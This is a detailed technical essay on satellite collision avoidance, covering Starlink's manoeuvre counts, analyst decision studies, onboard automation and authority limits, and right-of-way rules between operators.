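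SpaceX reports that its first-generation Starlink satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2026 and its second-generation satellites made 142,015. The total of 207,152 was up from 148,696 in the previous half-year.

| Risk left by each event | Chance of a collision in 1,000 events | In 207,152 events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 3.2 in a million | 0.3% | 48% |
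| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 19% |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.03% | 6% |

The right-hand column is for comparing policies and is not a forecast for Starlink. A burn may leave much less risk than the threshold, but the calculation omits untracked fragments and conjunctions in which no satellite moved. It also treats every stated probability as accurate.

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, makes the same argument in Pultarova's article. He puts the risk left after a Starlink manoeuvre at about one in a million and expects the fleet to have made a million manoeuvres in total as early as June 2027. On those figures, the chance of at least one collision would be 63%. That risk per manoeuvre is higher than the probability at which Starlink satellites now start to move, so it is probably a rough figure. At 3 in 10 million, the chance of at least one collision would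 be 26%, which is still far from negligible.

An operator can also work backwards from an acceptable total risk. To keep the total for 207,152 events at 1%, the risk remaining after each event could be only about 5 in 100 million. The total can't be seen from any single go/no-go decision, so whoever accepts it needs to be responsible for the whole fleet and to set the threshold with the total in mind.

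### The case against very low thresholds

Sgobba objects that the predictions are too poor to support such fine distinctions. Air drag changes with space weather, and in his view operators cannot tell a real threat from "statistical confusion". He says satellites frequently dodge threats that don't exist, burning fuel and shortening their working lives.

The formula for collision probability gives his objection some support. In the example with a 200 m miss distance, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 leads to a burn when σ is between 65 and 690 m. Lowering the threshold to 3 in 10 million widens that range to between about 42 m and 13 km. At the upper end of the wider range, a shift of a few hundred metres would change the risk very little.

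Frequent burns also make a satellite's path harder for others to predict. A second-generation Starlink makes one avoidance manoeuvre about every eight days, while the military typically screens a week ahead, so there is a good chance that the satellite will manoeuvre before the forecast ends. Operators of nearby satellites who use an old ephemeris may then plan around a path the satellite has already left.

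Defenders of a low threshold can answer that almost all avoidance manoeuvres are needless in hindsight, whatever the threshold. Of 10,000 conjunctions that each carry a risk of exactly 1 in 10,000, about 9,999 would end without a collision. At a risk of 3 in 10 million, an operator makes over three million burns for each collision it prevents. The burns can still be worthwhile if software handles them, each uses little fuel, and debris from a collision would endanger thousands of the operator's own satellites. Promptly publishing a new ephemeris removes much of the harm to neighbours who read it.

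The answer is convincing for well-tracked objects, for which a small burn removes most of the risk, but weak for poorly tracked ones. The total number of manoeuvres does not show how many fall into each group, so a regulator could reasonably ask for a breakdown by probability and σ.

Better data about a few objects might help. Ten satellites account for 13,541 of the Starlink manoeuvres, or 6.5%. The first on SpaceX's list, Tiantie Keji, caused 1,809, about ten a day. All ten have a named operator who could in principle supply a good ephemeris.

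### Six analysts and thirty conjunctions

Analysts who share a threshold may still make different decisions. In *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations* (2025), Ravi, Frueh and colleagues gave the same 30 high-risk conjunctions to six professional analysts from DLR, ESA, the Korean Aerospace Research Institute and the companies GMV and HawkEye 360.

The team took conjunctions from a 2019 ESA competition, enlarged the objects to raise the collision probability to around 1 in 10,000, and shortened the time to closest approach by 0.6 days. The analysts had to assume that the other object could not manoeuvre and that they could not combine the avoidance burn with a planned one. They chose go or no-go from messages, the last of which came at least a day and a half before the encounter. They also rated how critical each event was and how easy they found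 the decision, and gave their reasons.

| Analyst | Go decisions | Reasons to move | Reasons to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | Probability jumped or kept rising, even below the threshold | Encounter still far off, or probability steadily low |
| 2 | 9 | Worrying trend in probability, or a miss distance near or below 100 m | Large separation in height, or high uncertainty |
| 3 | 14 | High probability with little separation in height | Stable separation, or unreliable uncertainties |
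| 4 | 11 | Better tracking might raise the probability | Covariance developing steadily |
| 5 | 5 | High probability and small separation without large uncertainties | Large uncertainties would make the burn expensive |
| 6 | 1 | Probability above 1 in 1,000, or a miss distance under 100 m | All other cases |

All six analysts agreed on only three events. Agreement between pairs ranged from 37%, for Analysts 3 and 4, to 87%, for Analysts 5 and 6. Analysts 5 and 6 both nearly always chose to stay, so they would have agreed about 81% of the time even if they had decided independently. Analysts 4 and 5 exceeded chance by more, agreeing 80% of the time against an expected 59%. The expected agreement for Analysts 3 and 4 was 51%, so their 37% was no better than chance.

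The published figures also imply that Analyst 1, the most willing to move, decided against moving in the only event where Analyst 6, the least willing, chose to move. Analyst 1 chose to move 17 times and Analyst 6 once, and they agreed on 12 of the 30 events (40%). If Analyst 1 had also moved in Analyst 6's one case, they would have agreed on 14.

Some of the variation comes from policy, since one organisation uses a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and the others use 1 in 10,000. The rest comes largely from how people treat doubtful data. Analyst 1 would move when the probability was above the threshold and the trends were inconsistent, whereas Analyst 3 took unreliable uncertainty estimates as a reason to stay. Both positions are defensible, because moving guards against a collision and staying avoids a burn that might achieve little.

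There is probably less disagreement in everyday work than in the experiment, because Ravi and colleagues deliberately chose difficult events and the survey offered no option to wait. Some of the organisations normally consider messages up to 12 hours before the encounter. Analyst 1 gave a distant encounter as a reason for no-go, which in practice may well mean "not yet".

The researchers also combined the analysts' decisions, giving more weight to confident ones. With all six analysts, this produced two burns, 26 refusals and two ties. Without Analyst 6, it produced six burns and 24 refusals. Choosing the members of a panel that settles such cases is therefore a policy decision.

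### What a model can learn from analysts

For each analyst, the team wrote a set of rules that reproduced all 30 of that person's decisions. The simplest one moves the satellite if any of the last three messages gives a probability above 1 in 1,000. A perfect match with so few cases proves little, and the researchers themselves describe the rules as essentially overfitted. (The conference abstract by Ravi and colleagues describes an earlier design, with one analyst per organisation and five models that gave weights to different features of a conjunction. The finished paper replaced these with the six sets of rules.)

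An earlier neural network from the same line of work learned from 200 events that DLR analysts had classified. Because those labels were opinions, the network could learn how DLR makes decisions but not whether they are good ones. The team wanted thousands of examples for the new study, which would have been too laborious to label by hand, so it simulated 8,000 conjunctions with known outcomes. Half were misses of between 50 m and 500 m, and half passed within 50 m, which the team counted as collisions. The new network trained on 6,400 of these and was given only messages from at least a day and a half before the encounter.

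On the remaining 1,600 events, the network detected 93% of the collisions, and 84% of its go decisions were correct. The six sets of rules detected between 28% and 51% of them. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The network had trained on thousands of events from the same simulation, while the rules came from 30 events of another kind. The simulation also contained no unmodelled forces, whereas real satellites encounter changing air drag.

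The 84% depends on half of the test events being collisions. Judging by the published rates, the network also ordered burns for about 18% of the misses. If one event in 10,000 were a real collision, the network would order some 1,800 needless burns for each collision it caught. Real misses may be easier to recognise than simulated ones, but an operator should test the network on a realistic mixture of collisions and misses before relying on the 84%.

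The network chose to move in eight of the analysts' 30 events. It matched individual analysts on 50% to 77% of decisions, and again agreed most with Analyst 6, who nearly always stayed. It relied mainly on the separation between the objects and hardly used the collision probability, which most of the analysts ranked first or second. Nobody can say who was right, because the outcomes of those events are unknown.

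A model that copies an analyst can still be useful. Its output doesn't vary with the time of day, and it can filter out routine cases or give a second opinion. Two of the five organisations thought automation might help in these ways, while the other three thought it could make the whole decision. If the model's output differs from the analyst's decision, one of them has probably departed from the usual practice, and someone can find out why.

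However, agreement with an analyst doesn't show that the analyst's decisions are safe, and real outcomes accumulate too slowly to settle the question. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000 per conjunction, an operator that never moved its satellites would still have a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 conjunctions without a collision. A model trained on Analyst 1 and one trained on Analyst 6 could both match their analysts' decisions perfectly and run a fleet at very different levels of risk. The operator has to choose that level before deciding whose decisions the software should learn.

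## Setting which manoeuvres a system may start by itself

Once an operator has chosen a risk threshold, it can write a standing permission that lets software start a burn without anyone examining the conjunction. The permission needs other limits too, because software that checked only the threshold could use half the propellant to avoid a fragment, point a telescope at the Sun while turning, or fly into the path of a satellite that was already moving aside.

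### What the permission has to specify

The trigger defines when the software may act. It usually combines the collision probability with other quantities, such as the miss distance. In *A Modular and Scalable Collision Avoidance System for Enhanced Satellite Autonomy*, Oliveira, Lourenço and colleagues add the time left before closest approach. For most conjunctions that cause alarm, the estimated risk fades as tracking improves, so a trigger without a time condition would let the software manoeuvre three days before closest approach to avoid a risk that might have disappeared by the next morning.

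Conditions on data quality are easy to get wrong. McHugh and colleagues suggest measuring the predicted miss distance in standard deviations, a quantity called the Mahalanobis distance, and treating a value below 1 as a sign of dilution. In the earlier example, a miss distance of 200 m and a σ of 1,000 m give 0.2, and the test rightly flags poor tracking. A miss distance of 10 m and a σ of 50 m also give 0.2, but the collision probability is then about 2%, far above any operator's threshold. A permission that forbade burns below a value of 1 would therefore stop the software from manoeuvring in some of the most dangerous cases. A low value should lead to a request for more tracking but not block a burn when the probability is already above the threshold. The permission also needs limits on the age of the tracking data and on the disagreement between sources.

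A limit on the size of a burn caps the harm a wrong decision can do, but it must be large enough to achieve the risk reduction the operator requires. McHugh and colleagues simulated a satellite raising its low orbit with electric thrusters. An avoidance manoeuvre needed a speed change of about 10 mm/s when the acceptable collision probability was 1 in 100,000, and about 100 mm/s when it was 1 in 10 million. If an operator adopted the stricter target but left its limit at 50 mm/s, the software would often detect a conjunction it was not permitted to resolve.

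Limits on when and in which direction a satellite may thrust protect the satellite and its work. Polli, Gonzalo and Colombo (2025) list several constraints in *Autonomous collision avoidance with operational constraints*, for software they are developing for ESA. Electric thrusters should stay off in the Earth's shadow, an instrument may have to keep pointing at its target, the satellite has a maximum turning speed, and a thruster may have failed. In one test case, restricting the direction of thrust raised the necessary speed change by 14%, from 1.43 to 1.63 m/s. With and without the restriction, the burn left a collision probability of about 1.1 in 100 million, slightly above the target of 1 in 100 million. The difference is harmless, but a program that applied the target exactly would reject its own manoeuvre, so the permission should state a tolerance.

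The permission must also limit the new conjunctions that a burn may create and set how far ahead the software must check for them. Finally, it must list the cases that the operator reserves for people. These should include conflicting data and a satellite that has already begun to manoeuvre, because in both cases the software may be relying on a wrong path. A person can telephone the other operator, and Starlink staffs a line for such calls around the clock.

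SpaceX doesn't rely on people alone to avoid crewed spacecraft, although this is an obvious case to reserve for human decision. In a paper on space stations, SpaceX describes planning Starlink trajectories several weeks ahead to keep the satellites far from the stations. An operations team monitors the remaining conjunctions, and the automatic avoidance system stays on as a further safeguard. This is sensible because an operator that reserves a case for people must also decide what the satellite does when nobody responds.

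### Starlink's onboard cycle

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed public account of such a permission in use. It describes how Starlink satellites plan their manoeuvres. Four of its authors worked at SpaceX, so it is strong evidence that the decision was made on board at that time.

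A satellite first needs to know what is around it. When the 19th Space Defense Squadron screens a large volume around its planned path, the conjunction messages cover many harmless objects as well as the dangerous ones. Together they amount to a map of the neighbourhood, including places the satellite would reach only after a burn. SpaceX uploads this information, and the onboard software then works through the following cycle:

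1. About every ten minutes, it recalculates the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours.
2. It checks whether the satellite will stay inside its assigned box or, if it is climbing or descending, close enough to a planned trajectory. If not, it plans one or more burns to correct the path.
3. It compares the resulting path with the uploaded conjunction messages. If a conjunction exceeds the threshold, it changes the path and checks again until it finds one that is safe enough.
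4. It locks all burns due within the next 12 hours, or three hours for a satellite that is climbing or descending. After that point, only the collision-avoidance part of the software may change them.
5. It sends the chosen path and burns to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

During the lock, the program's routine planning can no longer change a burn, but its collision avoidance can. Hejduk and colleagues do not explain the choice of 12 hours, but the military's eight-hour screening cycle is a likely reason. If the satellite's plan reaches the squadron promptly, a 12-hour lock leaves time for at least one screening, while a three-hour lock does not. For climbing and descending satellites, SpaceX instead publishes a predicted path with a covariance wide enough to show other operators how far the software may let the satellite stray.

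Avoidance burns can come at shorter notice. According to Hejduk and colleagues, a satellite typically flies a manoeuvre within about five hours of finalising the plan, or within about an hour if it is climbing or descending. Other operators that depend on the eight-hour cycle may therefore learn of a burn only after it has happened.

Some burns also create new conjunctions beyond the 12 hours that the software considers. SpaceX accepts that the satellite will then have to manoeuvre again. This is reasonable for a satellite that often makes small daily corrections anyway, but it would be a poor fit for a science mission that had to shut down its instruments for each burn.

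This cycle requires no human approval. Tesmanian, an enthusiast blog, quotes SpaceX slides for the regulator that describe humans as "present in an oversight role". Starlink satellites manoeuvre so often that people can hardly be examining each manoeuvre.

### What has changed since 2023

SpaceX has lowered the trigger, as the previous section described, and the data now arrive much faster. In 2023 the software ran about 48 ten-minute cycles between military screenings, with fresh measurements of the satellite's own position but no new screening results for other objects. According to Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation*, screening results now typically arrive less than a minute after a trajectory is submitted. SmallSat News (2026) reports that Stargaze also detects unannounced manoeuvres by other satellites and feeds them into automated avoidance calculations. Other operators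 get fresher data too. In November 2025 Starlink updated the ephemerides it sent to the military's website three times a day, whereas SpaceX now publishes updates every hour.

SpaceX does not give current values for the ten-minute cycle, the 48-hour look-ahead or the 12-hour lock in either its July 2026 report to the regulator or its description of Stargaze, so these figures are best treated as 2023 practice.

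In its account of the unannounced burn in late 2025, SpaceX also argues for leaving people out of the decision. The burn cut the predicted miss distance from about 9,000 m to about 60 m, and the company writes that its response might have failed if it had needed human approval.

Lack of time is a doubtful reason for leaving people out of the decision. The Starlink satellite had its plan about four hours before the encounter, and ESA's team for Swarm Alpha once planned and flew an entire manoeuvre in that time, so a person on call could have approved the Starlink manoeuvre. The number of manoeuvres is a stronger reason for leaving people out.

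### Whether it matters where the software runs

Hejduk and colleagues consider the industry's usual definition of an autonomous satellite, one that plans, decides on and carries out manoeuvres on board, incomplete and sometimes misleading. They give the example of a satellite in constant contact with the ground. Because the satellite and the ground software could exchange all their information almost at once, moving the calculation from one to the other would make no difference to anyone else in orbit. It does matter whether other operators and the screening body can learn of the plan in time.

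Suppose two automated fleets fly at the same altitude, and each can plan and fly a burn within five hours, but news of the burn takes eight hours to reach the other fleet. When two of their satellites approach each other, each program relies on the other satellite's old path. Both satellites may burn, and the burns may put them on a collision course. An agreement on which satellite should move, the subject of the next section, would not be enough, because the other could make a routine correction at the same time. Moving both programs to the ground would not change the danger if plans still took as long to arrive.

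NASA and SpaceX applied this reasoning in their test with the four Starling satellites. Each satellite was designed to calculate the risk and plan a burn on board, but to fly the burn only after an automated hub on the ground had cleared it. The designers lowered the threshold so that harmless conjunctions would trigger the procedure. People monitored the system with kill switches and were to handle any serious conjunction manually. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA and SpaceX work to improve coordination of space traffic* reports that Starling planned and executed a manoeuvre by itself to avoid a Starlink satellite, using a screening service from SpaceX. This shows that the procedure can work, but one reported manoeuvre is too few to estimate how often it would fail.

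Hejduk and colleagues are right about the risk to other operators, and their argument implies that a standing permission should include a duty to publish every new plan before flying it. Starlink's *Space Safety Best Practices* recommends updating the ephemeris at every ground contact if possible. For the satellite's own operator, however, where the software runs still matters whenever contact is intermittent. Onboard software can use a GPS position from a minute ago, while ground software may have to use one from the last radio pass. People also cannot intervene between passes. But a ground system that uploads burns automatically gives them no more control than an onboard one.

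### ACTIVA, OCAD and decisions on the ground

ESA is studying several ways to divide the work. In one tender, it asks the contractor to determine which tasks belong on the ground and which on board. It also funds two projects led by the company GMV. ACTIVA develops the software that calculates the risk, designs a burn and passes it to the satellite's control system. OCAD is building a self-contained payload that would do the same work and also look for other objects with a camera and exchange plans with nearby satellites by radio. Oliveira and colleagues, who presented preliminary results in April 2025, combine ACTIVA and OCAD in one design and compare four concepts.

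| Concept | Work on the ground | Work on board | What the operator permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional | Calculates the risk, decides and designs the burn | Carries out the burn | One particular burn |
| 2. Refined decision | Designs and uploads a burn | Recalculates the risk, then flies or drops the burn | One burn, on a condition |
| 3. Refined decision and selection | Uploads a set of burns | Recalculates the risk and combines the uploaded burns | Any combination from the set |
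| 4. Onboard design | Uploads a list of nearby objects | Calculates the risk and designs the burn | Any burn within stated limits |

They ruled out a fifth concept, in which the satellite designs a burn and people on the ground validate it. In their view, any ground step after an onboard calculation brings back nearly all the delay and cost of a ground-based process, because the satellite has to wait for a radio pass and then for people. This is true when people validate the burn, but not when an automated check does so as quickly as Starling's hub.

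In the combined design, the software monitors each conjunction until the time left falls below a chosen multiple of a safety margin. It then recalculates the risk at regular intervals, but designs a burn only when the time left is shorter than the margin. With a margin of three hours and a multiple of four, for example, it would start recalculating the risk 12 hours ahead and design any burn in the last three hours. The control system treats the result like a command from the ground.

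The late design uses the newest data but may leave people too little time to handle one of the cases reserved for them. The software checks whether its burn would cause another conjunction, and plans a second burn if that conjunction would come after the original encounter. If it would come first, operators on the ground have to intervene, because the simplified onboard models can't optimise burns for several conjunctions at once. By then, the time left is shorter than the safety margin, which Oliveira and colleagues derive from the satellite's physical limits and orbit. Unless that margin also allows for a radio pass and a decision, the request for help may arrive too late for operators to act.

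Computing power is not the main obstacle. Oliveira and colleagues tested a standard method of calculating collision probability on more than 1,000 of ESA's conjunction messages. For the thresholds they considered, it always led to the same decision as the reference method. They expect it to take about five milliseconds on a small onboard computer. Polli and colleagues' method took at most seven milliseconds to design a short burn in tests on 1,438 conjunctions, but they have not yet determined under what conditions it might fail.

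It is less clear how much a later onboard decision improves safety. In their orbit-raising simulation, McHugh and colleagues compared a decision 12 hours before the encounter with one an hour before, using continuous satellite navigation data. The later decision required fewer manoeuvres, though not by orders of magnitude, and barely changed the number of dangerous conjunctions the system missed. It also left some conjunctions unresolved because the spacecraft had too little time to move far enough.

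For a mission like Swarm, the second concept looks like a good compromise, because a person approves the burn and the satellite can still cancel it without waiting for a radio pass. It would not fully replace the last pass, though, because a satellite out of contact would lack the kind of new radar data on the debris that helped Swarm-B's team cancel its burn.

### Fixed rules and learned decisions

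The onboard software can apply fixed rules or use a model trained on past or simulated conjunctions. An operator can check fixed rules almost completely before launch. Eight yes-or-no conditions produce 256 combinations, and a test program can try them all. It can also confirm that the rules cover every case and that raising the collision probability alone never turns a burn into a refusal. These tests show what the software will do with any data it receives, but not whether the thresholds are wise or the tracking data correct.

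A learned model is harder to check because it may respond to many continuous quantities at once, and nobody can try every combination. This is so even though a trained model can give the same answer to the same input every time. Testing gives an error rate for conjunctions similar to those in the test set. Gonzalo and Colombo, who proposed a learned decision module for a small satellite in 2021, acknowledge that real examples are scarce and suggest generating artificial ones. Oliveira and colleagues chose established methods for calculating risk instead of machine learning, partly because of the computing power machine learning may need.

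In Gonzalo and Colombo's design, a supervising program checks that the model's command lies within preset limits before any burn. The satellite's main computer, which keeps the final authority, then handles the command like one from the ground. In effect, the model only proposes a burn, and the preset limits determine whether it is allowed. The operator can test those limits as thoroughly as any other rule. The main computer's authority is a weaker safeguard if its designers assumed that people had already checked every command from the ground.

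The limits catch a burn that is too large or comes at the wrong time, but they can't detect when the model fails to order a burn that is needed. An operator therefore also needs a fixed rule for cases where the model orders no burn. It could require the software to alert a person whenever this happens at a collision probability above 1 in 1,000, or to fall back on the fixed rules if nobody is in contact. Gonzalo and Colombo's proposed flight experiment would test both kinds of error safely by sending the satellite messages about imaginary debris, with warnings from one orbit to seven days ahead. Some of the cases would require no manoeuvre.

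### An authority table for one satellite

The table below gives hypothetical rules for a 500 kg low-orbit satellite with chemical thrusters, onboard avoidance software and a ten-minute radio contact every six hours. The software evaluates a burn only if the collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. It checks the rows from bottom to top and applies the first one in which any condition is met.

| Authority | Condition | If nobody responds |
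|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Burn of up to 5 mm/s | The burn goes ahead |
| Act unless vetoed | Burn of more than 5 and up to 20 mm/s, with another radio contact before it starts | The burn goes ahead |
| Ask first | Burn of more than 20 and up to 100 mm/s, or of more than 5 mm/s with no further contact before it starts; remaining risk above 3.2 in a million; thrust more than 20° from the line of flight; tracking of the other object more than 24 hours old; sources more than three standard deviations apart; other satellite due to burn before closest approach; crewed spacecraft within 50 km of the new path | The satellite stays on its path |
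| Never act | Burn above 100 mm/s; start less than 30 minutes before closest approach; tracking more than 72 hours old; higher total collision probability over the next seven days | The satellite stays on its path unless people command a burn themselves |

The 5 mm/s limit is based on how far the satellite would drift after a mistaken burn. A burn of that size along the line of flight moves the satellite about 1.3 km from its old path in a day, according to the rough formula in the previous section. Controllers can easily correct a drift of that size.

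Two events show how the table works near that limit. In both, the predicted miss distance is 200 m, σ is 100 m and the collision probability is about 7 in 10,000. The satellite has to move about 185 m to reduce that probability to 3 in a million. All the tracking is recent, and no reserved case applies. The events differ only in when the warning arrives during a radio contact.

In one event, the satellite can burn four hours before closest approach and needs a speed change of about 4.3 mm/s, so the software starts the burn by itself. In the other, it can burn only three hours before and needs about 5.7 mm/s. The next contact comes after the encounter, so nobody could veto the burn later and the software must request approval first. Unless someone approves the burn during the same ten-minute contact, the satellite stays on its path and keeps the full collision risk of 7 in 10,000.

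After an hour's delay, a burn that would have been automatic will therefore probably be refused, although the danger is the same and people have less time to help. A better table would let the software make burns of up to 20 mm/s alone when no further contact remains before the encounter. Controllers would regain contact within about six hours, and by then even a mistaken burn of that size would have moved the satellite only about 1.3 km, the same distance a 5 mm/s burn moves it in a day. An operator may still prefer the stricter table, but whoever signs it should record that they accept a risk of 7 in 10,000 in such cases.

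## Agreeing which of two manoeuvring satellites moves

An operator can check its burn against everything it knows and still cause a collision if the other satellite burns as well. Suppose satellite A is due to pass 100 m above satellite B, with R = 10 m and σ = 50 m as in the earlier examples. The collision probability is 27 in 10,000, so both operators want to act. Another object prevents A from going higher, so its operator plans to drop 300 m and pass 200 m below B. B's operator plans to drop 200 m and pass 300 m below A.

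Either burn alone would cut the collision probability to 7 in a million or less. Together, the burns put the satellites at the same height and raise the probability to 2%, about seven times what it would have been if neither satellite had moved. Airliners' avoidance systems prevent this by exchanging signals so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. In 2023, satellite operators had no established standard for such an exchange between machines, according to Hejduk and colleagues.

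Satellite operators have mostly relied on telephone and email to agree which satellite moves. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues describe a predicted close pass in late August 2019 between a Starlink satellite and a large ESA Earth science satellite. A week ahead, the probability of a collision was about 1 in 50,000, and SpaceX told ESA that it did not plan to move. The probability later rose above ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. ESA wrote again, got no answer after several attempts, and moved its own satellite without knowing whether SpaceX had changed its mind and was about to move too. SpaceX later said that a bug in its email system had kept the messages from its team.

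A rule about who moves cannot settle a case in which the two sides disagree about whether there is a conjunction. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had to avoid Starlink satellites twice. The United States replied that its own tracking had shown no significant probability of collision, and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to make contact.

### What happened to Iridium 33

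The 2009 collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 is a poor example of two satellites manoeuvring into each other, because Cosmos 2251 was derelict and could not manoeuvre. Hejduk and colleagues nevertheless write that a very similar scenario led to the collision. Shepperd's *Subsequent Assessment of the Collision between Iridium 33 and COSMOS 2251* gives the account of an engineer who was at Iridium that day. Iridium 33 fired a thruster at about 07:10 and 08:00 UTC on 10 February to rejoin its group of satellites, and it hit Cosmos 2251 at 16:56.

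The burns were routine and changed the satellite's speed by only 4.3 mm/s in total. By the rough formula for early burns, this moved it about 430 m along its path by the time of the collision. The hypothetical authority table in the previous section lets software make avoidance burns of up to 5 mm/s on its own, so a size limit like that would not have prevented this collision.

Iridium knew its own manoeuvre plan but had only public orbit data for Cosmos 2251, which had an error of one to two kilometres even before the orbit was projected forward. The US military had much better orbits for both objects, but Iridium had no way to tell it about a burn. Secure World Foundation (2012) adds that neither the US nor the Russian military was screening either satellite anyway.

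In 2011 Iridium and the military combined their archived data to see what each would have known. Shepperd reports the collision probabilities for 9 February, the day Iridium planned the burns. The probability was effectively zero with military data alone, and about 1 in 1,000 with Iridium's own orbit and planned burns and the military's orbit for Cosmos 2251. Iridium normally used a wider covariance because its software was known to understate its uncertainty several days ahead, and this raised the probability to 3.3%. The wider covariance would have triggered an alarm on 7 February, when the probability without it was still about 1 in 100 billion.

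Iridium still had time to avoid the collision after the burns. It could reach its satellites at any moment through links between them, and Shepperd calculates that it could have started an avoidance burn at 15:45, about half an orbit before the collision. The accident is therefore strong evidence for sharing plans and realistic covariances, but it does not show how two operators should divide the work of avoidance, because Cosmos 2251 could not manoeuvre.

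### Agreements between two operators

The simplest agreement makes one party responsible for every avoidance manoeuvre. Under NASA's agreement with SpaceX, that party is SpaceX. NASA must publish each of its own planned manoeuvres in an ephemeris at least 24 hours ahead and then keep to the plan. That leaves time for about three of the military's eight-hourly screening runs before the burn.

Hejduk and colleagues call the arrangement effective and workable, but it has drawbacks for both sides. SpaceX flies all the avoidance burns, and NASA gives up the freedom to change course at short notice. Nathan Benz, project manager of the Starling test described below, told NASA that some observations can't wait three days for a satellite to reposition, and that a reaction time of a few hours would make new ones possible. Any similar agreement should also state what happens if the operator that has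 promised to hold course receives a late warning about debris, since it would then have to break the promise or accept the risk.

This division suits a busy constellation and a partner that rarely manoeuvres. It would not protect two automated constellations that both plan only hours ahead (see the previous section). Hejduk and colleagues also doubt that one company could take on every manoeuvre once there are several large fleets.

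SpaceX uses a different arrangement, which it calls time-domain deconfliction, for satellites that climb or descend through Starlink's orbits. The transiting satellite's operator is responsible for avoiding a collision while closest approach is still far off, and SpaceX becomes responsible as closest approach nears. If the other operator doesn't act or only partly reduces the risk, SpaceX can still move its own satellite. The two operators don't have to contact each other for each encounter.

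The gain in reliability could be large. If each operator failed to act in one conjunction out of 20, and the failures were independent, both would fail to act in only one out of 400. The failures won't be fully independent, because bad tracking of one satellite can mislead both operators.

The two operators' turns should be separated by at least the time it takes to publish and screen a new plan. Suppose responsibility passes to SpaceX 24 hours before closest approach, and the other operator burns an hour before that. If news of the burn takes eight hours to arrive, SpaceX's software will be working with the wrong path for the first seven hours of its turn. The gap could need to be most of a day with the military's service, but it could be much shorter with a hub that returns results within a minute.

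SpaceX says it coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months to May 2026. Other satellites moved for a Starlink fewer than 20 times outside time-domain agreements. The company finds it hard to establish how often they moved under those agreements, because the two sides don't have to report to each other.

### Right-of-way rules

No operator can negotiate with every other operator. Borowitz and colleagues count more than 650 operators in 77 countries in 2023, which makes over 200,000 possible pairs. Under a general right-of-way rule, two operators who have never been in touch could each work out which of them has to move.

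To compare such rules, Borowitz and colleagues simulated a year of traffic among the 5,824 satellites working in low orbit in January 2023, leaving out debris and close approaches within a single large constellation. Whenever a collision probability exceeded 1 in 100,000 three days ahead, the simulation assigned one satellite to move, and that satellite manoeuvred a day before closest approach. Ties went to the satellite with the lower catalogue number, usually the older one.

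| Who moves | University | Civil government | Military | Commercial | Manoeuvres in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of all satellites* | *3.2%* | *6.8%* | *3.7%* | *86.3%* | |
| Heavier satellite | 0% | 8.7% | 3.1% | 88.2% | 9,747 |
| Lighter satellite | 2.1% | 11.5% | 3.7% | 82.6% | 9,716 |
| Military first, then civil, university, commercial | 0.2% | 8.3% | 6.0% | 85.5% | 9,534 |
| Commercial first, then university, civil, military | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 98.3% | 10,168 |
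| US satellite | 2.1% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 81.9% | 9,805 |

The rule hardly changes the number of manoeuvres, but it changes which satellites make them. Military satellites moved 576 times when they came first in the order and 15 times when they came last. Borowitz and colleagues suggest that making the lighter satellite or the US satellite move is arguably fairest, because each group's share of the manoeuvres is then closest to its share of the satellites.

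That conclusion depends on the simulation's assumption that every satellite can manoeuvre. When the lighter satellite had to move, university satellites made 207 burns, though many real ones have no thrusters. Such a rule would sometimes assign the burn to a satellite that can't manoeuvre and give right of way to one that can.

The fuel results need checking too. Borowitz and colleagues find that making the heavier satellite move would use significantly more propellant overall, which is plausible because a heavier satellite needs more propellant for the same change in speed. But their published totals imply that a civil government satellite changed its speed by about 0.12 m/s per manoeuvre under the rule that the heavier satellite moves, and by about 2.7 m/s under the rule that the lighter one does. Changing the rule should not make the same kind of burn more than 20 times larger. The higher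 figure is close to the average for commercial satellites, many of which have weak electric thrusters, so the simulation may have given every satellite that type of manoeuvre in some runs. Until someone explains the difference, the size of the fuel saving remains uncertain.

For the simulation, the team had to compile one authoritative list of satellites because the sources disagreed on the mass, owner or country of some of them. Two real operators using different lists could each conclude that the other should move.

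### What happens when some operators ignore the rule

A further study by Borowitz, Gunter and colleagues, in *Exploring the Impact of Compliance with Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management*, looked at operators who don't follow the rule. It simulated one month with about 67,600 objects, most of them satellites in planned constellations, and compared three rules:

- Under guidelines from the Space Safety Coalition, an industry-led group, the more manoeuvrable satellite moves.
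- Under a geometric rule, both move, in directions that depend on their relative positions.
- Under a shared rule, both move and each makes half of the total change in speed.

The team added up the collision probabilities of all conjunctions in which nobody moved, which gives the expected number of collisions. When three-quarters of the designated satellites complied, the geometric and shared rules led to four or five expected collisions a year. When half complied, the figure was eight to eleven. Under the Coalition's guidelines it was 0.55, or about one every two years.

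Much of this gap comes from what the team assumed about the second satellite. In the runs with the Coalition's guidelines, the second satellite always moved if it could when the designated one did nothing, but in the runs with the other two rules, if one satellite did nothing, its partner did nothing either. Real operators would probably fall between these extremes. If the backup under the Coalition's guidelines also failed half the time, about a quarter of the conjunctions would go unresolved, and the expected total would probably be several collisions a year. The study is better evidence for having a backup than for choosing one particular rule.

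In another run, only US operators followed the Coalition's guidelines. This left 219 conjunctions unresolved in the month and an expected one or two collisions a year. When Guowang, a planned Chinese constellation of nearly 13,000 satellites, was the only fleet that never moved, the expected number of collisions for the month was only 0.018, mostly from a single dangerous conjunction. Other fleets, especially Amazon's Kuiper, moved instead.

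The Coalition's guidelines also leave many cases open, because operators of equally manoeuvrable satellites are supposed to discuss which one moves. About 95% of the simulated objects belonged to automated constellations and therefore to the same class. Guowang and Kuiper alone had 746 conjunctions with each other in the month, and each would call for a discussion under the guidelines. The simulation instead broke these ties by catalogue number.

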